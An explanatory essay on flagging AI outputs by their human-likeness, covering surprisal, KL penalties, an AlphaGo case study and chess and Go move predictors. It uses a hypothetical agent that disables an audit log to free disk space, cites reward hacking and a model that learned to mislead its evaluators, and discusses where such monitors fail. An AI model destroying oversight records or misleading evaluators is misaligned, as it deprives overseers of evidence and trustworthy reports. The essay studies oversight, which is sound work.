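# Using a model's own estimate of human-likeness to flag outputs for extra scrutiny

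## What a human-likeness estimate is and how it could direct scrutiny

A human-likeness estimate is the probability that a model assigns to an action or a piece of text, assuming a person produced it. Many AI systems contain a network that can compute this estimate, and developers can add one to most others. For safety, developers could use the estimate to flag individual outputs for closer checking, and to help keep a system's behaviour close to that of people during training.

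Take an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools over many steps, whose job is to keep a company's server from running out of disk space. It proposes to switch off the audit log, the record of who did what on the machine. This would work, because the log is what fills the disk. A second model, trained on the commands of human administrators, gives the proposal a probability of 1 in 10,000. Somebody now has to decide whether to look closer. The agent may have found a shortcut that administrators overlook, or it may be about to destroy the only evidence the company would have after a break-in. (One in 10,000 is also the figure that became attached to move 37, the most famous move of the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.)

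The estimate is needed because people cannot look closely at everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been careless because the code was not their own, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative, but neither easily explains the decline over a session.

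*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, reserves human review for certain moments, such as when an agent behaves unusually, and warns that reviewers do worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. But unusual behaviour is not always bad. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), nobody can approve each action of an agent on a long task, so monitoring "needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one". A human-likeness estimate measures only how unusual an action is, so its value as a warning depends on how often unusual actions are also bad.

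### Where the number comes from

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s). For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response (*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, 2025).

An imitation model is a policy trained to predict what people did, whether or not they chose well. Engineers collect records of human decisions, such as Go games or administrators' command histories, and train the network to give high probability to the choices people made. If most administrators neglect their backups, an accurate imitation model will give neglect a high probability.

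A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training on rewards. Since people wrote most of that text, it can serve as a rough imitation model for anything people do in writing. Getting an estimate out of it takes some craft, because base models treat an instruction as text to continue and not as a command, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, wanted to know how likely a person was to accept an offer in a bargaining game. They gave the model the rules and the dialogue so far, ended the prompt with an unfinished data field labelled "decision", and read off the probabilities of the possible next words. The estimate is then

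p(accept) = P("accept") / [P("accept") + P("reject")].

If "accept" gets a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the estimate is 0.6, and the remaining 0.10 is on words that are not decisions. Shapira and colleagues excluded any pair of models in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on decision words. This precaution was necessary because that share fell from around 90% to below 10% for base models when they replaced the data field with a looser ending. Such an estimate therefore depends on the format of the question as well as on what the model has learned about people.

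One can also ask a chat model how likely a person would be to produce a given output. Anyone can do this, even without access to a model's internal probabilities. But the answer is itself an output of the chat model, so it carries any bias the model acquired in training.

The quality of the estimate depends on which network produces it. The acting model's own probability for switching off the log measures how inclined that model was to do it and gives no information about administrators. An earlier version of the same network, saved before the training on rewards, gives a better estimate. Developers can keep such a copy, but outsiders often cannot get one, which is why Shapira and colleagues had to use only models with downloadable weights. Anyone without a copy needs a separate network, which may not predict the relevant kind of human work well.

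The acting model is a poor source for the estimate because of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent, often with rewards. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) scored models on how well they predicted the choices of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. The base model beat its post-trained descendant in almost every direct comparison. Greater decisiveness after post-training cannot fully explain this result. A model that had only become more decisive would miss the noise in human behaviour but still pick the most common human choice, so its accuracy would stay level or rise. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell.

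Shapira and colleagues suggest that human raters reward answers they approve of, which tend to be fair and cooperative, whereas people who are bargaining bluff and retaliate. In games of several rounds, base models predicted human choices better than post-trained models in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models predicted better in one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people's choices are closer to what textbooks predict. Telling the models to predict what a human would do hardly helped, as base models still predicted better in bargaining and negotiation by 105 comparisons to 3.

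*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adds a reason not to let a model score itself. When models trained on human feedback continued their own text, their top choice for the next token (a word or fragment of a word) had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. If such a model's output is scored by the model's own probabilities, it will look ordinary almost whatever it contains. Li and colleagues tried to undo the change by training the models further on ordinary text, but the models still predicted that kind of text worse than base models given the same training. The effect of further training depends on its target, though. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a language model tuned on the recorded choices of experimental participants, predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not met.

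### Surprisal and KL divergence

Probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000 are awkward to compare and to add up, so researchers usually work with their logarithms. The surprisal of an action is minus the logarithm of its probability. Writing h for the policy that stands in for people,

surprisal of a = −ln h(a | s).

Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A certain event has a surprisal of 0, and every tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 nats, so the audit-log command has a surprisal of 9.2 nats. Surprisals add up over the steps of a sequence, so a long command scores higher than a short one just because of its length, unless the surprisal is averaged per token. Binz and colleagues use the same quantity, which they call negative log-likelihood, to score how well a model predicts people.

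Surprisal belongs to a single action. To compare whole policies one needs the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), the average extra surprisal of one policy's actions when another policy scores them:

D(π ‖ h) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / h(a)], summed over all actions a.

It is zero only when the two policies are identical. Suppose the agent with the full disk has three options, and its policy π differs from the human policy h as follows.

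| Action | h (people) | π (agent) | Surprisal under h, in nats | Term in D(π ‖ h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 0.8000 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Ask the server's owner | 0.1999 | 0.10 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| Switch off the audit log | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 9.21 | +0.69 |

The terms in the last column sum to 0.62 nats, nearly all of it from the log. Swapping the two policies, so that administrators act and the agent's policy is used for scoring, reduces the divergence to 0.14 nats, because administrators almost never take the action on which the policies differ most.

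### Flagging an output and penalising a policy

Flagging an output means sending it to a person or another AI system for a check that takes more time or resources. With the threshold at a probability of 1 in 1,000, the log command is the only one in the table that gets flagged. The agent issues it in one decision out of ten, compared with one in 10,000 for a human administrator. If the reviewer finds that switching off the log is a good idea, the flag was a false alarm and the command goes ahead after a delay.

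A KL penalty acts earlier, on what the system learns to do. During training it lowers the reward as the policy departs from a reference policy, the one from which the developers measure departure, often a base model or an imitation model. The system then learns to maximise

average reward − β × D(π ‖ h),

where h is now the reference policy and β sets the price of each nat. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, a paper from 2024, takes its title from the informal version of this rule, and goes on to argue that the rule can fail with capable agents. In its exact form the penalty shifts the system towards high-reward actions in proportion to how probable they already were under h.

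The two uses can give opposite verdicts on the same agent. An agent that always asks the server's owner never raises a flag, because administrators ask in a fifth of cases and a threshold on single actions cannot detect a change of habit made up of ordinary ones. Yet its divergence from h is 1.61 nats, more than two and a half times that of the agent in the table, so its penalty would be correspondingly larger, even though its behavior is only annoying. Another agent might behave almost exactly like people but switch off the log once in 1,000 decisions, ten times as often as they do. The flag would catch every instance, but the agent's divergence is about 0.001 nats, so the penalty would be very small. A penalty on the average is therefore a weak guard against rare disasters.

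Developers hope that the penalty will curb reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward in a way its designers did not want. If the disk agent's reward measures only free space, switching off the log scores well. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes how the measured score in such training typically keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls. Staying near human behaviour should help to the extent that people rarely use the hack. However, some hacks resemble ordinary human behaviour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade its evaluators even when it was wrong, and such persuasion is fairly common in human writing.

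The usual measure for flags is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. If surprisal is the detector, an AUROC of 90% means that the bad action was more surprising in nine out of ten such pairs. Guessing gets 50%, and a lower figure would mean that bad actions look more ordinary than good ones. AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, which is convenient, but it also doesn't account for how rare bad cases are, so a detector with a high AUROC may still overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

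### Unfamiliar errors and reasonable people

Both uses assume that people judge familiar behaviour better than unfamiliar behaviour, and that AI systems can make errors unlike human ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for both assumptions in their essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). Societies have long experience of how people go wrong. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention flags, and surgical teams count their instruments before they close a wound. Such safeguards work because human errors follow a pattern. They occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, they cluster (one slip in calculus suggests more), and they increase with fatigue. People who make them will also often admit that they don't know.

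Schneier and Sanders argue that language models break this pattern. Their mistakes are scattered across subjects and stated with full confidence. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A reviewer who has checked the difficult parts of a business plan has no reason to suspect a mistake about something as basic as what money is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise holds that AI systems err in patterns that reviewing their outputs does not detect.

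The essay argues from examples from the chatbots of its day and measures nothing. It concedes that people in opinion polls, like models, give different answers when a question is reworded, and that many of the tricks that get models to break their rules are also used by human con artists. Other tricks would fool no human, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters. The essay's argument also does not fully carry over to a human-likeness estimate, because a confident falsehood can be highly probable as text. A Manhattan judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers' briefs normally cite cases, so an estimate based on wording could easily have passed this one.

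*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes that incident and proposes that AI developers borrow a test from American law. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, and Rane wants the same question applied to AI systems. Under this test, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes, especially whether a person could have understood the mistake, worked around it and limited the damage. The test is objective. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land despite his neighbour's repeated warnings, and it burned down the neighbour's property. He pleaded that he was not clever enough to have foreseen the fire, but the court made him pay. Rane argues that an AI model's record of erratic behaviour likewise does not excuse more of it. It follows that an agent's conduct should not be judged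 by its own habits.

However, a human-likeness estimate measures only how probable a behavior is, not how reasonable it is. Rane gives the example of texting while driving, which the average driver may do occasionally but the reasonable driver does not. An imitation model trained on real drivers would give texting a substantial probability and so would not flag it. A reasonable interpretation can also be a minority one. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a man "carries" a gun that is in his car. The majority surveyed newspapers, found that the word had this wider sense about a third of the time, and adopted it. Rane asks whether a reading could still be reasonable if only one person in 100 shared it, but does not answer. Courts have resisted defining such standards numerically. When a Nevada trial judge told a jury that "beyond a reasonable doubt"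 was about seven and a half on a scale of ten, the state's supreme court reversed, holding that the concept was "inherently qualitative".

An estimate can therefore at best stand in for the legal test, and it will be least reliable where people commonly behave badly or where a good course of action is rare. Rane makes an exception in the second case for programs such as those for Go and protein folding, which succeed by finding solutions that people would not ordinarily produce, as long as they stay on the board or in the simulation. Rane requires a model that deals with society at large to meet at least the human standard. That rule would cover both the disk-cleaning agent and an agent whose odd proposal was better than anything its administrators had thought of.

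## A recorded case: moves 37 and 78 of the AlphaGo match

In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo estimated the human-likeness of the moves it considered. Google later published two of these estimates, one for a move by AlphaGo and one for a move by Lee.

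### A search that starts from human habits

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the network that produced the estimates. The team trained it to imitate human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 online games on the KGS Go Server, all by players of 6 to 9 dan, the server's upper ranks. The network gives a probability to each legal move. On a million positions kept out of training, its most probable move matched the human's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

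This network predicted people's moves well, but it did not play very strongly on its own. A version of AlphaGo that used only this network to choose moves was rated 1,517 on the paper's scale, compared with 2,890 for the full program on a single machine. A gap of 230 points means the stronger side wins about 79% of games.

The difference came from search. AlphaGo ran many simulations, each of which followed a line of play from the current position, evaluated where it led, and updated an average value for every move along the way. Half of each evaluation came from a value network, which estimates who will win, and half from playing the game out quickly with a cruder move predictor. At each step the simulation followed the move with the highest

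score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the prior, the probability the human-trained network gave to move a. N is the number of times the search visited the position, and n(a) is the number of those visits that continued with move a. The constant c was 5. The second term is a bonus that is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the search visits the move. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

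Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has one usual move with a prior of 50% and a value of 0.10, and one rare move with a prior of 1 in 10,000. The rare move's value counts as 0 until the search tries it, when it turns out to be 0.30. Other moves can be ignored.

| Visits so far | Score of the usual move | Score of the rare move | Next visit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.005 | usual move |
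| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.050 | usual move |
| 50,000 | 0.111 | 0.112 | rare move |
| 50,001 | 0.111 | 0.356 | rare move |

The search first tries the rare move after about 50,000 visits. From then on, the prior hardly matters, and the move receives every visit because of its value. By about 100,000 visits it has overtaken the usual move and becomes AlphaGo's choice. If its prior had been 1 in 1,000, the search would have first tried it after about 1,200 visits.

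A low prior therefore makes the search consider a move later but does not exclude it. Chris Maddison, one of the program's developers, explained in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the search begins from human-like preferences but can "overwhelm that bias" when it finds a better move. Some other programs of the time did exclude moves. Tian (2016), in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, reports that DarkForest, the program he had built at Facebook, searched only the three or five moves its network ranked highest.

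AlphaGo used its human-likeness estimate in the opposite way to a safety flag, because its search examined improbable moves less closely than others, at least at first. This is a sensible way to save computation, since most moves that no strong player would consider are bad, but it also leaves the program least prepared for a good move that people seldom play.

### Whether the estimate was really about humans

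DeepMind had a stronger network that could have supplied the priors. It started as a copy of the human-trained network and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, until it won more than 80% of games against the original. But the full program played better with the original. Silver and colleagues write that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas training on wins concentrates on a single best move. They used the stronger network to generate the games that trained the value network.

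That paper describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The best evidence about the version that played Lee is *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, which calls it "similar in most regards" to its predecessor and lists the important differences. The networks were larger and trained for longer, and the value network learned from games played by the whole program. The paper lists no change in the source of the priors. Maddison, speaking from the match, also described the policy network as trained to mimic human experts. Okun, reporting for American Go players on a talk by Silver in 2017, wrote that the Lee version's networks had learned from skilled human games and that only the next version learned entirely from self-play. His report is imprecise on details, since it describes the value network as learning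 from human games too. Still, the three accounts agree about the policy network, so it is reasonable to treat the published figures as estimates of human play.

It is less certain how exact the figures are. The 2015 version adjusted the network's probabilities with a softmax temperature of 0.67 before the search used them. By the usual convention, a temperature below 1 lowers the probabilities of rare moves. If Google took its figure of 1 in 10,000 from after this step, the network's original estimate may have been closer to 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000. Google described the figure for move 37 as the chance of the move "being played by a human", which suggests the unadjusted estimate, but did not explain the calculation.

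### One move by each player

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally do this close to the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth line. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis led the project and has an interest in the story, but AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides independent support. It reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

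Lee played the other improbable move, move 78 of the fourth game. AlphaGo had a strong position when he wedged a stone between two of its stones. Google put the probability of this move at 1 in 10,000 as well. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79 and resigned after move 180. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis said during the match that the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the figure fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo played the odd-numbered moves, so it made four moves, from 79 to 85, while its estimate of its chances was badly wrong.

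Lee's move may not have been sound. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), started on the day of the game, one player reported that two commentators could not make the wedge work against correct answers, but another had heard that two leading Chinese professionals had found lines that favoured Lee. Tian thought AlphaGo could have kept its lead with the right reply.

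Tian's explanation of the failure begins with the prior. DarkForest's network ranked the wedge 31st among the possible moves, so AlphaGo had probably spent few simulations on it and had not searched deeply enough by the time it had to answer. Simulations are divided first among the program's own moves and then among the opponent's replies, so an improbable reply gets a small share of an already reduced number. Tian also suspected the value network. Based on the paper about the 2015 version, he assumed that it had been trained on games between networks playing without search, which often misjudge whether a group of stones can survive, and that it might have learned their errors. The value network that faced Lee had in fact been trained on games played by the whole program, which weakens this part of the explanation. DeepMind had not yet published an analysis, so Tian, who developed a rival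 program, was making an informed guess, but some fault in the value network would fit the long delay before its output fell.

### Applying a flag to the match

A rule that flagged every move with a human-likeness estimate of 1 in 10,000 or less would have held move 37 for a closer check. A professional player might well have rejected the move, as the commentators' first reaction suggests, and AlphaGo would have lost one of its best moves. A deeper search would probably have supported it. The usefulness of a flag therefore depends on the check that follows, and reviewers who are weaker than the system may reject good moves along with bad ones.

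A rule that flagged only AlphaGo's own moves would have missed move 78, because Lee played it. Applied to both players' moves, the same rule would have raised an alarm just before AlphaGo's mistake. It would have shown that the game had reached a position the program's model of human play had rated very unlikely, and with extra thinking time at move 79, the program might have found the right reply. The match gives a more encouraging example of this use of the estimate, as a warning about the situation an AI system is in, than of its use to flag the system's own outputs.

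The published figures do not show whether the flag would have caught AlphaGo's errors, which is the most important question for a safety flag. Neither Google's announcement nor Tian's analysis gives a probability for move 79 or any of AlphaGo's later moves. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) notes that DeepMind's commentaries on the match include the program's real-time assessments, but these estimate who is winning, not what a person would play. Anyone could get approximate figures today by running a later model of human Go moves on the game record.

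The flag would have caught move 79, AlphaGo's reply to the wedge, if that move was a strange one. If it was the natural-looking reply, many people would have played it, and the flag would not have fired when it was most needed. From move 87 on, the flag matters less because the value network's output had already fallen, which served as a warning.

The match shows that a machine's action can be both very unlike human behaviour and very good, but not how often this happens. Google chose these two moves from 1,033 because they were spectacular, and it did not publish the estimates for AlphaGo's ordinary moves, its other strong moves or its blunders. Without those estimates, nobody can calculate what share of flagged moves were bad, or what share of bad moves a flag would catch.

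Somewhat broader evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games. Silver and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on human moves. The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training, and later won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. In Go at least, a system can move away from human play and improve. But Go has an exact rule for who has won, and AlphaGo Zero trained on that rule directly, so it had no faulty reward to exploit.

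### How many false alarms a Go player would cause

Although the match gives no error rate, arithmetic limits how often such a flag would interrupt a human player. Suppose the human model is calibrated, which means that people play moves it rates at 1% about one time in a hundred, moves it rates at 10% about one time in ten, and so on. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. Even if almost all of them fell just below the threshold, together they would have a probability of at most

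250 × 1/10,000 = 0.025.

A person would therefore make a flagged move at most 2.5% of the time, so a 200-move game between two people would produce at most five flags on average, though a single game could have more. Lee made 516 moves in the match, going by the game lengths in CWI's *AlphaGo*, a collection of game records at a Dutch research institute. A calibrated model would flag at most about 13 of them on average. The true number is probably much lower, since most legal moves in Go are absurd and have probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. If even five flags a game were too many, a threshold of 1 in 50,000 would reduce the maximum average to one.

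The limit does not apply to AlphaGo's 517 moves, which came from a different policy that could in principle have played a flagged move every time. The flag is therefore informative about departures from human play, because a player who sets it off ten times in every game is very unlikely to be choosing moves the way the people in the training data did.

Calibration is the weak point of the argument. The 57% accuracy figure measures only how often the network's first choice was right, not whether its estimates for rare moves were accurate. DeepMind could have checked those estimates on its million test positions. If they were accurate, people would have played at most about 25,000 moves rated below 1 in 10,000. Even if the network passed that check, its estimates might be wrong for Lee. He was far stronger than most people on a public server and may have played some moves much more often than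 they did.

The limit is also low only because a Go player has few options. A language model may choose each token from a list of 100,000, which makes the limit 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 false alarms per token. That is uninformative, since each token can cause at most one. As far as this argument shows, the threshold that causes at most five false alarms in a game of Go could flag almost every word a person writes.

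## How well models predict what people do

A warning based on human-likeness can be no better than the model of humans behind it. Researchers can measure such models most exactly in chess and Go, because online servers record millions of moves along with the position and the player's skill rating. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, which is how often the model's most probable move in a position from a real game is the one the person played.

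### Chess players

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine networks built like the chess-playing system AlphaZero. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band on the server Lichess, where the average rating is about 1500. The bands started at ratings from 1100 to 1900. The test left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Maia correctly predicted 46% to 52% of the remaining moves, and each network was most accurate for players rated near its own band.

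Programs designed to win did worse at predicting human moves. Versions of Stockfish, the leading traditional program, matched 33% to 41% of them, and the best version of Leela, an open-source copy of AlphaZero, matched 46%. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted players at almost every level better than the weakened versions that websites offer as easier opponents. A system can therefore be about as good as a person at a task and still make quite different decisions.

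Maia, a chess model that predicts human moves, does not look ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it explore just ten continuations before choosing a move, its accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points. Suppose a capture looks attractive but loses the queen three moves later, and 60% of club players fall for it. A network trained on their games would predict the capture. With search, the model would detect the lost queen and switch to a safer move, so it would play better but predict those players less accurately. Binz and colleagues similarly found that post-training made language models more useful but less human-like.

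People look ahead too, especially strong players. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, a model that adapts its search. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people, this method kept Allie's strength within 49 rating points of the intended level on average. It improves prediction only very slightly, as the table below shows.

The original Maia networks were trained separately, so *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) then introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as the most accurate predictor of human chess moves. *Chessformer* compared the models on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

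| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest to the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Six years of work added between five and six points. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, since the same person may play different moves in the same position on different days. Strong players are easier to predict, at least for the newest models. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) tested several models on 4.8 million blitz positions from April 2026. Maia-3's accuracy rose from 51% for players rated below 1000 to 62% for those above 2200.

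Much of the recent gain comes from giving models more context. Chess players follow plans and run short of time, so the earlier moves and the clock help to predict what they will play. *Otter* (2026) reports an accuracy of 55.2% for a model that receives the previous moves and the clock, and 47.6% for a version that receives only the position. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they added the seven previous positions, but not when they added more. Tang and colleagues left out the earlier moves because, in theory, a position contains almost everything a player needs to choose a move.

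An action can look improbable, and so be flagged, only because the model lacks the context that explains it. If an administrator has just copied the audit log to another machine, a command to switch off the original is much less surprising. A model that scores each command in isolation would still give it a probability of 1 in 10,000.

### Which people the model describes

Human behaviour varies between groups, so a developer who wants a human-likeness estimate has to decide which humans to measure against. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the Maia chess networks for the lowest and highest rating bands chose the same move in 65% of positions, compared with 79% for the most similar pairs.

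According to *Extra Networks*, a page on special-purpose networks for the free Go program KataGo, its developers released a network in July 2024 that predicts human moves across ranks and historical periods. The user chooses whose moves to predict by entering a rank for amateurs or a year for professionals. *Extra Networks* suggests using the network as a filter in teaching software. If a student made two equally bad mistakes, the software could skip the one that even somewhat stronger players would make and show the one that most players of the student's rank avoid. This filter is a small-scale version of flagging outputs for scrutiny, and it works only if the rank entered matches the student's.

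Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested the network on 1,000 games at each rank from 18 kyu (near-beginner) to 9 dan (the top amateur rank). It predicted moves best when its rank setting was close to the players' real rank. When set to a high dan rank, it gave extremely low probabilities to many of the weak players' moves. Ordinary beginners' moves would therefore often trigger a flag based on expert play.

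A model of people in general has the opposite weakness, because experts' habits can make a move look normal for everyone. Suppose that masters play a certain sacrifice 30% of the time when they can, that other players play it once in 10,000 times, and that one player in 100 is a master. A model of the whole population gives the sacrifice a probability of about 3 in 1,000. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, this model won't flag the move when a beginner plays it, although a model of beginners would.

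How well a model predicts people also depends on when its training data was produced. KataGo's network has separate settings for amateur games from before and after AlphaZero-style openings became popular. A model trained only on the earlier games would probably rate some of today's common openings as rare, because people have since learned them from programs. Models that imitate people in any fast-changing kind of work will go out of date in the same way.

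Even for the right population, the estimate can depend on small differences in settings. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily as they raised the player's assumed rating in 1% of positions with the separate Maia networks, and in 27% with Maia-2. Some of the irregularity may be real, since players can get worse at something while they learn, but much of it is probably noise. Because of that noise, a move close to the threshold might be flagged for a player rated 1400 and passed for one rated 1500.

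Modelling the individual would avoid the need to choose a group. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) adapted Maia to each of 400 players and improved accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. This took a lot of data, and for players with only 1,000 games the personal models matched 49.7% of moves, compared with 52.7% for the nearest ordinary Maia. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) tuned Maia-2 on particular players and gained only half a point, but argues that move accuracy is a limited measure of style.

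Personal habits are nevertheless strong enough to identify people. From 100 games, the personal models correctly identified which of the 400 players had played them 98.3% of the time, or 98.9% when the researchers used only serious mistakes. People therefore differ in their mistakes at least as much as in their good moves, and an error that is routine for one person may be very unusual for another.

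### From the likeliest move to the rare tail

As with AlphaGo's network, move-matching accuracy does not test the small probabilities that a flag depends on. Hsueh and Ikeda give an example in which eight of ten players choose one move and two choose another. A model that gives these moves probabilities of 80% and 20% has the same accuracy as one that gives them 60% and 40%, because both rank the same move first. Hsueh and Ikeda therefore also calculate the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the moves people played, which is 0.61 for the first model and 0.55 for the second. The average surprisal is minus the logarithm of this mean.

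Average surprisal is a better test of the probabilities, but it is still a weak test of the rare ones. Suppose that people make some kind of odd move once in 1,000 turns and a model puts the rate at once in 10,000. The error increases the average surprisal by only

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 nats.

For comparison, KataGo's human network has an average surprisal of about 1.4 nats on the moves of 9-dan players, a thousand times more. A model could therefore come first in every published comparison and still be wrong by a factor of ten in the tail, where the flag operates. Johnson trained on squared error instead of surprisal, which penalizes errors there even less. The same mistake adds less than 0.000002 to a loss that can be as high as 2.

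*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* directly checks calibration, and the models did well. But the check covered only the move a model rated most probable in each position. When there are 30 legal moves, the most probable one must have a predicted probability of at least 1 in 30, so this kind of check can't test calibration at probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000.

In Johnson's results, the person's move was among ChessMimic's five most probable in 91.3% of positions, so people play a move outside the top five about once every 11 or 12 moves. Flagging all these moderately unusual moves would produce two or three flags per player in a typical game. Johnson's sample is also large enough for the test of much rarer moves that DeepMind could have run on its own positions.

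Evidence from Go suggests that the probabilities can be badly wrong. Hsueh and Ikeda noticed that people tend to reply close to the opponent's last move, while KataGo's network predicts replies that are too far away. In a game between two 1-kyu players, White answered a stone by playing right next to it. The network had given this natural reply a probability of 7.7%, and a distant capture 72%. Hsueh and Ikeda then reweighted the network's probabilities in favour of nearby moves so that the average distance matched that of real players.

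| Players' rank | Moves matched before | Moves matched after | Maximum boost to a near move relative to a far one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 40.0% | 46.8% | 26 times |
| 1 kyu | 47.4% | 51.9% | 16 times |
| 9 dan | 56.3% | 57.8% | 4 times |

In the 1-kyu example, the correction raised the estimate for White's reply to 41% and lowered the estimate for the capture to 24%. The likely cause is again missing context, since Hsueh and Ikeda point out that the network does not receive the preceding positions. Corrections this large are worrying for anyone setting a threshold, because multiplying a move's odds by 16 can easily push it across the threshold.

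A second experiment by the same researchers suggests that the network also errs in the other direction, probably giving bad moves too much probability overall. They matched it with Go programs of roughly the same rank. When it always played its most probable move, it won between 82.5% and 97.5% of games, because choosing the favourite works like a majority vote and removes individual mistakes. When it chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, it won only 24.5% to 38.5%, whereas a perfect model of players at that rank should have won about half. This evidence is uncertain because the programs' ranks are only approximate and one terrible move can decide a game. A flag based on this network would interrupt people for some natural replies and miss some moves that people hardly ever play.

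Models of people are also worst at predicting mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the worse a human move was, the less often Maia predicted it, though Maia still predicted blunders better than Leela did. So ordinary human blunders will make up a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) built separate models for seven skill levels and measured the surprisal of each move. The models' predictions were less certain in the middle of the game, perhaps because players then have more reasonable options. A fixed surprisal threshold would flag more moves at that stage even if players were behaving no more strangely than usual.

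### Choices outside games

General language models have learned a surprising amount about human behaviour from predicting text. GPT-3.5 was not designed to imitate chess players, yet in the comparison by Monroe and colleagues it predicted their moves better than Maia-2 did, perhaps because it received the earlier moves and Maia-2 did not. The usual objection to using a language model as a stand-in for people is that it may have learned what people write about their behaviour rather than how they behave. This objection is weak for chess, where written game records show what players did, but stronger for administrators, who publish more advice than command histories.

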